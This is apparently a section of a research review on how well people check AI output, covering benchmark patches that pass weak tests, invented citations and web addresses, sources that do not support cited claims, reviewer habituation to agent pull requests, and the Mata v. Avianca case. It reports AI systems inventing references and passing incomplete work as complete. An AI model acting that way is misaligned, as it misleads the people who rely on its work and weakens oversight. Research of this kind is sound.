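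*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used an AI to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. The AI first wrote tests for code that a fix affects but the existing tests never run. Then it wrote faulty patches that could pass the tests, and added new tests to expose them. The researchers reran 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests, and 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped from first place to fifth.

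One task was to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The program accepts the password only as text, but a user might have stored it as a number. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches passed without converting numbers to text. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, the researchers attributed 47 failures to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

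The share of patches rejected depends heavily on the tests. An earlier set of strengthened tests, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. Either UTBoost missed many errors or the new tests reject some correct patches, or both.

Yu and colleagues found that their new tests were too strict in 53 of the 500 tasks. Those tests required details of the developers' own fix, so the researchers removed or rewrote them. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out, that is the share of tasks with faulty new tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Excluding those 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches.

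Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, rechecked 90 passing Django patches, of which the stronger tests had rejected 60 and accepted 30. AI agents applied written rules to all 90, each author checked a third of them, and the first author settled every proposed change. They found that eight of the 60 rejected patches were correct and three of the 30 accepted patches were wrong. Seven of the eight correct patches had been rejected over details that the issue never specified, such as the name of a helper function, and the other because the test was broken.

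These corrections reversed more rejections than acceptances, but they could still raise the estimated error rate. The stronger tests reject about 167 of every 1,000 passing Django patches and accept 833. If 52 in 60 of the rejected patches are wrong, and 3 in 30 of the accepted ones, there are about 145 errors in the first group and 83 in the second. The total of 228 would raise the estimated error rate from 17% to 23%. This figure is very uncertain, because 3 in 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 26%, and the researchers drew only one patch per task from each group. However, auditors who recheck only the work they rejected will miss any errors in the work they accepted, so they cannot find out that their estimate is too low.

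A larger doubt is what counts as correct. For 32 of the 55 patches that Shen and colleagues finally labelled wrong, an AI judged that the issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. An experienced developer might meet some unstated requirements without being asked, such as handling a numerical password, but others are choices that the original developers happened to make. Counting only clear breaches of the written issue will therefore turn up far fewer errors than comparing each patch with the official fix.

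Before they rechecked the labels, the researchers asked current AI checkers to review the 90 patches, with tools to run the code and write their own tests. Judged by the corrected labels, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at its lowest effort setting and 45% at high effort. But when the researchers left out the 32 doubtful patches, the data no longer supported a benefit from higher effort.

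### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because models had increasingly seen its tasks in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported that OpenAI audited the new benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026.

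OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of a coding benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then inspected the code, ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement on each task. Separately, five software engineers reviewed the same 286 tasks. The agent-led review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

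Some tests demanded details the instructions never mentioned, and some instructions left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. These faults can make a good solution fail. Other tests were too weak, so an incomplete solution could pass. Engineers identified weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1% (about 30) for the agent-led review.

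The two reviews disagreed most about weak tests, the fault that matters most to someone relying on a pass. To notice a weak test, an auditor has to imagine a wrong solution that would satisfy it. An overly strict test is easier to spot because working solutions keep failing it. But the engineers more often gave one task several labels, which may have made the agents look further behind than they were. The engineers' judgements overlapped with 74% of the problem types that the agent-led review identified.

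Neither group closely examined the 445 tasks that the filter passed over, so the 30% estimate could miss faults in them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* raises a related problem with an OpenAI audit that examined tasks models had failed. Such a sample can show how tasks go wrong but not how common the faults are in the whole benchmark.

Broken tasks do not always lower a model's score. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70% of the total, so a model that scores 80.3% must also have passed broken tasks making up at least 10% of the benchmark. A model might pass a broken task because the tests are weak, it guesses an unstated requirement, or it remembers the original fix.

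*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a way to check whether a test is too strict. The researchers loosen one requirement and regrade patches that agents have already written. They accept the looser test only if the original faulty code still fails it and the official fix and the patches that passed before still pass. Any patch that newly passes had failed because of that requirement. On tasks they had flagged as too strict, 90% of 2,434 failing patches failed only the tests of the requested change and broke nothing else, compared with 51% of 812 on unflagged tasks. Overly strict tests would produce this pattern, but so would difficult tasks that agents only partly solved.

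### Problems left in public code

Benchmark patches are rarely used outside the benchmark, but *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines AI-written code in real projects. The researchers collected 302,579 *commits*, or saved changes, from 6,299 public GitHub repositories. Each commit carried an explicit mark of one of five coding assistants, such as Copilot or Claude. The researchers used *static analysis*, which searches code for known risky patterns without running it, to check the code before and after each commit. If a warning appeared only afterwards, on a line that the commit had changed, they attributed it to the commit.

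The researchers found 484,366 problems, all from 9.1% of the commits. Most (89.3%) were *code smells*, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but not necessarily wrong. Another 6.0% concerned correctness and 4.7% security. In the latest version of each project, 22.7% of the problems the researchers could trace were still there (105,364 of 464,900). The share was almost the same among problems more than nine months old.

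More than four-fifths of the correctness problems involved a name that the code used without defining it. Unlike a silent defect, this normally crashes the program when it reaches that line. Static analysis can find undefined names because the mistake is visible in the code's text. It would not flag the faulty median function or the code that ignored refunds, so the study could not measure how many defects of that kind the commits contained.

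In one case, the coding agent Devin added code with an undefined name to Firecrawl, a popular tool for extracting text from websites. The maintainer took 42 days to fix it. The error would affect only people who used the function containing it during those weeks, and the project's history does not show how many did. The same information is missing for all 105,364 surviving problems, so some may be in code that runs constantly and others in code that nobody uses.

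The other 77% may have disappeared without reviewers finding them, because Liu and colleagues counted a problem as gone even if someone had deleted or rewritten the file for another reason. They also collected commits from all branches, the separate copies in which developers try out changes, so some of the code may never have reached the main version. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 problems by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms.

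The study also does not show that AI writes worse code than people, because it has no human comparison. People often use AI without leaving a mark, so the researchers were not confident they could find a purely human sample. AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) does compare AI commits with human ones, and its results are more favourable. Developers reverted (undid) Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, but reverted those of another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often. For all three agents in its analysis of bug fixes, a fix followed an AI's change to the same file less often than chance would predict. This is evidence against a general rise in defects. But developers only undo or fix problems they notice, so weaker checking of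 AI code would also produce low rates. The agents may also have had easier tasks.

### References that do not exist

Checking whether a cited work exists takes little expertise, yet invented references have passed peer review at leading conferences. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) audited accepted papers from three machine-learning conferences and one security conference. They counted a reference as invented only if the work did not exist or its author list was substantially wrong. Usually under 1% of references met this definition, but about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented.

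Even when few references are invented, many papers can contain one. If one reference in 200 were invented, and the invented ones were spread at random, about 22% of papers with 50 references would contain at least one. In practice, invented references cluster in certain papers, so the proportion of papers affected is lower.

Audits of the same conference can produce very different rates. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 and published 100 confirmed cases of invented citations in 51 papers, or about 1%. An employee checked every flagged citation by hand, according to Fortune (2026). Neither this figure nor the one from Russinovich and colleagues is a complete count, because GPTZero included only cases that it had confirmed and that nobody had reported before, while Russinovich and colleagues estimated the number of likely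 cases.

Invented references have risen sharply in other fields of computing. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found 20 papers with such references at language technology conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025. According to Nature (2026), the share of papers affected rose from about 0.3% to 2.6%. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference. People confirmed that the works did not exist, and the organisers rejected the papers.

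The rate is much lower in medicine, but it is rising there too. *Fabricated citations*, a 2026 letter to The Lancet by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, reports an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. The audit found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025. It reached one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

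When three people checked 500 of the audit's results, 91% of the references flagged as invented really were. The researchers did not measure how many invented references the audit missed. According to Practical Neurology, it also left out references without a PubMed identifier, so it could miss invented ones among them. The audit could not establish the cause, which might be careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct or companies that sell fake papers.

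AI research tools that search the web make this mistake more often. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten systems. Between 5% and 18% did not open, depending on the system. They looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classified it as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, 3% to 13% of all the addresses had probably never existed, though some may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

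*Deep-research agents*, which run many searches and write a long report, invented 10.7% of their web addresses, compared with 4.8% for models that made a simpler search. But the study included only two such agents. Google's invented 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%. Google's supplied nearly three-quarters of the two agents' addresses, so the 10.7% mostly reflects one product. All ten systems are now old, and a tool that tests links can remove most dead ones before a person reads the report.

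### Real sources that do not support the claim

Unsupported claims are far more common than missing sources. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested SourceCheckup, a system that splits a medical answer into statements and compares each one with its cited source. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4 with retrieved documents, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of answers contained such a statement. SourceCheckup also used GPT-4 to judge the statements, but its judgments agreed with those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

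An 88% agreement rate leaves room for substantial error in the estimate. If the judge were wrong about 12% of both supported and unsupported statements, it would mark about 20% as unsupported when the true rate was 10%, and 30% when the true rate was about 24%. The 30% figure therefore probably overstates the problem somewhat, unless the judge's mistakes were mostly unsupported statements marked as supported.

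More recent models still made this kind of mistake often. In the audit by Onweller and colleagues, the sources supported between 39% and 77% of the claims that leading models cited them for. When the researchers raised the limit on an agent's searches and other tool calls from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

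Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models confuse facts when they have to combine many sources. The study's method may also explain part of the fall. The AI judge of relevance was given only the first 5,000 characters of each source. If the judge of factual support was given the same extract, it would have marked a claim as unsupported whenever the evidence came later on the page. Longer reports also tend to contain more sentences that the scoring attaches to a citation meant for something else.

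Tests of current models suggest that the problem persists. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) asked six systems, including OpenAI's Astra and Luna, whether earlier papers had already studied a research question. In one test, the researchers supplied the papers. The systems' answers included 38 claims that a paper nearly matched the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of them (68%). The systems' own checks removed 21 of the 26 wrong claims but also three of the 12 correct ones. Five of the 14 remaining claims were wrong. The test covers only one kind of claim, so 68% is not an error rate for citations in general.

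Unsupported numbers can be particularly hard to notice. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) traced numbers in papers written by AI research agents back to the agents' own files. Of 53 numbers without support, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run, and six did not appear at all. A checker that only searched the files for each number would approve the 47. One annotator relabelled 20 claims without seeing the original labels and agreed with them 75% of the time, so the classification was not always clear-cut.

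### Answers that are wrong

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, examined how often AI assistants answer questions about the news incorrectly. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 20% of the assistants' answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and 45% had at least one significant problem of some kind. The 45% includes accurate answers that were badly sourced, so it is not the share of wrong answers, though people often quote it that way. The 20% counts any answer with a major inaccuracy, even if the rest of the answer was correct.

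| What the audit counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses that probably never existed | 3–13% | Rao and colleagues |
| Biomedical papers with an invented reference, early 2026 | 0.4% | Retraction Watch |
| Cited claims without support, leading models | 23–61% | Onweller and colleagues |
| Medical statements without support, GPT-4 with retrieval | About 30% | Wu and colleagues |
| News answers with a major accuracy problem | 20% | AIB |

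The rates use different units and come from different systems, so they can't be combined into an overall error rate. News answers were not necessarily more reliable, even though their rate was lower than most of the rates for unsupported claims. An answer with many claims is more likely to include an unsupported one, and journalists looking for major inaccuracies would not count minor ones.

The news study also measured problems per answer rather than per reader. Its overall rate would match what the public receives only if people asked similar questions and used the four assistants in similar proportions. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, so the overall rate depends heavily on Gemini's share of the answers. The assistants have also changed since October 2025. Even an up-to-date rate would not show how many readers noticed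 an error, opened the source or acted on what they read.

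## What review logs and surveys show about reviewers at work

GitHub keeps a public record of reviews on open-source projects, including who wrote each one, when, and whether it approved the change. Researchers can use it to follow the same reviewers for months as they gain experience with AI-written code. The record shows how reviewers behaved, but not how many errors they missed.

### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

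*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each written at least ten reviews of pull requests by AI agents such as Copilot, Devin and OpenAI's Codex. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025. The study compared each person's earliest reviews with their latest.

| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
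| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The paper also compares the first and second halves of each person's reviews, between which approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. This reflects the same steady trend as the figures in the table, where the gap looks larger because the table compares only the two ends of the trend. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

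At an approval rate of 42%, most of the other 58% of reviews contained only comments and did not turn the change down. Among reviews that either approved or requested changes, the share of approvals rose from 71% to 88%. The overall rate can also rise when reviewers comment fewer times before approving, even if they approve no more pull requests. A reviewer who comments twice on a change and then approves it has an approval rate of 33%, while one who comments once and then approves has a rate of 50%. The second reviewer may have received better code or asked for less.

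Approval rates rose for agents' work but fell for human work, so a general increase in leniency does not explain the rise. To test for one, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the time when an agent had written the change and 37.8% when a person had. By June, the rate for human work had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' work was about ten points higher.

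However, this comparison uses monthly totals, and too few people had enough reviews in both periods for the researchers to track individual changes. The pattern could also appear without any change in standards if developers gave agents the simpler work. The typical agent pull request did not get smaller, which is some evidence against that explanation, but size is not a reliable measure of difficulty.

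### Learned trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was usually good. They may have had too much to review and approved changes to clear the backlog. Or they may have fallen into the habit of approving.

The rise in approvals is consistent with reviewers learning to trust the agents, especially as the main agents in the study all received updates during 2025. The researchers tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of time, since the agents may have improved over the period. They fitted a statistical model for each of 343 reviewers and found that the number of reviews a person had done predicted approval, while the date contributed little. But a reviewer's experience grows as time passes, and the median reviewer wrote only 17 reviews, so the data can't separate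 the two effects well.

A comparison between agents is also inconclusive. Among people who reviewed work from more than one agent, approval rose by about nine or ten points for Codex, Copilot and Devin. Such similar increases suggest a change in the reviewers, since the three products are unlikely to have improved equally. But in the larger samples that included people who used only one agent, the increases were 9.1 points for Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and only Copilot's was clearly above zero.

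The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second, which is the evidence for the workload explanation. The longer wait counts against the idea that reviewers approved changes the moment they arrived. It does not show whether they spent more or less time reading, because most of those hours may have passed before they opened the page. If a backlog led people to approve, approvals should have been more common after long waits, but the average correlation between waiting time and approval was only 0.08, too weak to distinguish from chance. This is only weak evidence against the workload explanation, because waiting time is a rough measure of workload.

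Yu and colleagues favour habituation over learned trust as the explanation for rising approval rates, because comments fell as approvals rose. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate stayed steady wrote about as many as before. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more often while inspecting the code just as closely. But someone who believes errors have become rarer has good reason to inspect less, since each check is less likely to find one. The drop in comments therefore doesn't rule out learned trust. Comments are also an imperfect measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads every line of a sound change may have nothing to say.

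The rise in approvals may explain part of the fall in comments, even if reviewers read as carefully as before. Reviewers who object to something usually withhold approval, so approvals probably contain fewer comments than other reviews. If approvals contained no comments at all, the other reviews would have averaged 1.40 comments at the start. Had that average stayed the same, the rise in approvals alone would have lowered the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, close to the observed 0.79. The true contribution is smaller because some approvals do include comments. The paper does not report comments on approvals separately, so it is unclear how much of the 22% fall reflects less careful reading.

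The study did not measure code quality, which its authors acknowledge as a crucial limitation. If the agents' work improved enough, a careful reviewer would also have approved more of it. Researchers could test whether reviewers became careless by checking a sample of early and late approvals for defects. If they did, the late approvals should contain more of the defects that the same reviewers used to catch.

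### The wording of review comments

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, tested whether reviewers' comments became vaguer or more repetitive over time, which could be a sign that they were reviewing with little care. Across 10,104 comments by the same group of reviewers, they found no reliable decline in any of four measures: the variety of the vocabulary, how predictable the words were, how often a comment referred to specific code, and whether it asked a question or suggested an action. Comments averaged 17.6 words at the start and 17.5 at the end.

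Reviewers commented less often, but their comments were about as informative as before. This is evidence that they had not stopped engaging with the code, but it is mild, because half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, which left little room for a decline to show.

Changes in approval tended to come before changes in how specific the comments were. The researchers had expected any change in wording to come first and thought it could serve as an early warning.

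A subtler method did find a change. *Sentence embeddings* represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, so a computer can measure how much two texts differ. Each reviewer's later comments differed more from their earlier ones than they would have if the same comments had been put in random order. But the changes had no common direction, and a reviewer's comments could change because they moved to a different part of a project, without their becoming less careful. The researchers then trained what they call a habituation classifier on these differences, but it learned only to tell late comments from early ones, which it did somewhat better than guessing.

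*Beyond Lexical Metrics* reports the same rise in approvals as the first paper, but it uses the same 400 reviewers and the same 11,429 reviews. Two of its three authors also worked on the first paper, so it is not an independent replication. It shows that the calculation can be repeated, but anything unusual about these projects or these seven months would affect both papers equally. It describes approval of human-written work more cautiously, as having no clear trend, where the first paper described a decline. An independent replication would need different reviewers and, ideally, a count of the defects they let through.

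### Fewer changes merged without review

A reviewer's approval rate doesn't account for changes that nobody reviewed. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the pull-request histories of public projects where agents were active. In mid-2025, these projects merged more than half of agents' pull requests without human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written pull requests.

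This finding and the habituation finding can both be true, although Agarwal and colleagues present them as opposites. This one is about whether anyone reviews a change, while habituation is about how critical the reviewers are. The two periods also barely overlap, since the habituation data stop in July 2025. People could even catch more errors overall if they reviewed more changes but were less critical of each. Suppose they review half of all changes and catch half of the errors in them, so they catch 25% of all errors. If they later review 86% of changes but catch only 40% of the errors in those, they catch about 34%.

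The trend also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had assigned the agent the task. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. A developer who assigns a task to an agent knows the purpose of the change but is less detached from it than a colleague would be. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' work received more independent review than human work if they counted these developers as reviewers, but less if they counted them as authors checking their own work.

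### Commands approved and plans rejected

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. These figures come from the same announcement as the company's study of dangerous commands, so Anthropic has the same commercial interest in them.

We can't tell whether a 97% approval rate is careless without knowing how many requests users should have refused. If one request in 200 were harmful, a perfectly careful user judging only on safety would approve 99.5%. The evidence that people miss dangerous commands comes from the study of 1,053 testers, which planted one such command in each session.

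The 39% figure shows that users don't accept everything the agent proposes. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach or want to add a detail, and few people have a preference about a command that lists files. To compare how closely users review each, Anthropic would need to know how often they reject bad plans and bad commands.

Many users no longer see some permission requests, which reflects a deliberate and perhaps poor choice rather than habituation. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

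Anthropic also took a sample of real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the classifier. These figures come closer to measuring outcomes than approval rates do, but they do not give the rate of harm across all sessions. Users also chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work. And if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, that would create a gap by itself.

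### From approving to interrupting

An earlier study gives a more favourable account of experienced users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

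Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, the rise in automatic approval is not neglect, because experienced users also interrupt more often than beginners.

That is a reasonable argument, but the change in interruptions is modest. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the same figures and says in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Also, not every interruption is a correction. Across all users, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or correct the agent, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had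 what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If these shares are the same at every level of experience, beginners interrupt to give context or corrections in about 1.6% of turns, and experienced users in about 2.9%.

Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance, and they may have differed from other users from the start. The study was published five months after 19 September 2025 and covered people who had signed up after that date, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily probably liked it early on. Claude Code's default settings also contribute, since they required approval for every action until the user changed them.

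Whether interrupting an agent can replace approving its actions depends on the kind of error. A person watching the agent can stop it from editing the wrong file or pursuing a bad approach, but is much less likely to notice a silent defect, such as the code that ignored refunds. Interrupting also comes too late for a command that deletes data in a second. Some runs are too long to watch closely, since people can keep up close attention for only half an hour and, by January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes. People who supervise this way still have to review the finished work, and the study did not measure whether they did.

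Only one part of the study compares human involvement with results. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests they stepped in less because the agent needed less help. But Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, and it could easily have counted work with a hidden defect as a success.

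Human involvement was also lower on more complex tasks. In a sample of actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

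### What developers say about their checking

Surveys can cover trust and understanding, which logs do not record. The most quoted figures come from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), based on a survey of 1,149 developers in October 2025. In it, 96% said they do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% said they always check it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells software that checks code, and one chapter of the report promotes it. In *The AI trust gap*, a post on Sonar's website, Okuneva uses the two figures to suggest that teams are becoming less vigilant.

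The wording of the questions makes the contrast less striking, because respondents rated how far they agreed with a statement. The 96% includes everyone who did not "completely agree" that they trust AI code, even those who somewhat agreed. The 48% includes only people who completely agreed that they always check it. Another 27% somewhat agreed and 14% disagreed. A developer who checks 19 changes out of 20 might well choose "somewhat agree", so the survey does not show that half of developers let AI code through unchecked. It also did not measure how closely they check.

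*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 people in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. A high rate of manual review can therefore include a lot of partial reading.

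The survey found that 47% of respondents work in organisations that rely on coding agents to review code the same agents wrote. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of all respondents reported both self-review by agents and manual review of most or all AI code, so a person usually still looks at the code. In addition, 74% of respondents said that people always or usually verify what an AI review tool flags. This removes false alarms but cannot catch errors the tool missed.

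Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach users. The other organisations have no direct way to tell whether a rise in approvals comes from better code or weaker review.

### Stated caution and recorded approval

Reviewers describe themselves as warier of AI code than the approval records suggest. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 239 practitioners, apparently the same one used in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Respondents said how likely they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automatic tests. For simple clean-up work, 86.2% were likely to accept it from a person and 73.6% from an AI. The gap was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, where the figures were 52.3% and 19.7%. Passing tests is weak evidence for refactoring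 because the tests may not cover the behaviour that is supposed to stay the same.

Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps overstate the effect of AI authorship, because everyone answered the question about human work first and the two questions differed slightly in wording. Even so, the gaps are in the opposite direction to the one Yu and colleagues recorded in June 2025, when reviewers approved agents' work more often than human work.

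Some of this difference may come from what each study measured. A reviewer can demand more explanation for AI work and still approve it after receiving an answer. The two studies also differed in how they dealt with time. Someone can be stricter with AI than with colleagues but less strict than they were six months ago, and a one-time survey would not detect the change. People may also describe how they review at their best. Of the 200 respondents who gave substantive answers about how their habits had changed, 62.5% said they now test AI code more actively, for instance by running it themselves, but nobody compared these answers with what the respondents did.

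Rahman and colleagues found no reliable evidence that people who had reviewed more AI code described fewer safeguards, as would be expected if exposure to it made them less cautious. They warn, however, that the survey might have been too small to detect such a relationship.

### Tired reviewers

Reviewers repeatedly report fatigue when researchers ask about their work. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and then surveyed 2,590 more. The paper does not name the company, but three of its four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. In the survey, 56% agreed that reviewing drained them more than it did before AI-assisted coding, while 24% disagreed. And 53% said they had less patience and focus for it than before. One interviewee said they "no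 longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

About a third of respondents (35%) also said that at least half the time they had not reviewed as thoroughly as they wanted, and 47% said this happened more often than before, while 19% said it happened less often. The pressures they described included larger pull requests, colleagues waiting for approval and managers who assumed that AI had made everything faster. One interviewee said that people in a rush want an approval rather than a review.

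These answers support the workload explanation more strongly than the waiting times in the GitHub logs did. People said they lacked time and energy, which is different from having come to trust the AI. But they may misjudge the cause, because complacent or habituated reviewers do not necessarily notice that they are checking less. Only about 9% of those invited responded, and people who found reviewing difficult may have been more likely to answer.

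The survey also suggests a harmless reason for writing fewer comments. Most respondents (71%) said their reviews now focus more on higher-level concerns, such as the design and purpose of a change. A reviewer who makes one comment about the design instead of three about individual lines would look less diligent by the measure Yu and colleagues used. But some interviewees had moved to higher-level review because they were overloaded and could no longer read everything.

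### Changes that nobody can explain

Reviewers also complain that they cannot find out why the code is the way it is. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 37.9% of the substantive answers about communication described having to reconstruct missing intent or context. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) explains that an agent may weigh several options while it works, but tools usually discard that reasoning once the code is ready. The person who submits the change may never have understood it, so the reviewer has to work out its purpose from the code.

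Practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues analysed say that when the intent behind code is lost, reviews take longer and are less rewarding, and reviewers have nothing to compare the code with. The researchers used an AI model to help sort 3,100 blog posts and online discussions, and built a theory of how such factors affect one another. In one part of the theory, a heavy workload leads to shallower reviews, so reviewers learn less about the code and their later reviews get worse. Agarwal and colleagues present this as a theory to test. Their sources include marketing by companies that sell review tools, and people with strong opinions are more likely to post.

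The survey by Newman and colleagues gives a more mixed picture. Of its respondents, 49% said authors were unable to explain their own changes more often than before, while 26% said this happened less often. But 47% said written descriptions now lacked context less often, while 20% said they lacked it more often. A pull request can therefore come with a fuller description and an author who understands it less. Respondents were evenly divided on whether missing reasoning prevented an effective review more or less often than before. Lost intent may mostly slow reviewers down, but they cannot always tell when a review has failed.

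Using AI to help with reviews did not clearly ease the burden on reviewers. In the same survey, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet people who used it reported, on average, slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who did not. This may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

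## Incidents in which checking failed

Approval logs rarely record what happened after an approval, but court orders, accident reports and official letters sometimes do, because someone investigated and made people explain what they had checked.

### A case that the lawyer could not find

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted earlier decisions in which a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT, which he had never used. It supplied names, citations and excerpts, and he relied on them in a filing of 1 March 2023. The lawyers later admitted that six of the decisions did not exist.

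Schwartz was not admitted to the federal court hearing *Mata v. Avianca*, so Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases it cited. According to Judge Castel, LoDuca simply trusted the work of a colleague of more than 25 years. But Schwartz had earned that trust in state courts, without using ChatGPT and apparently without ever handling a case under the aviation treaty that governed this claim.

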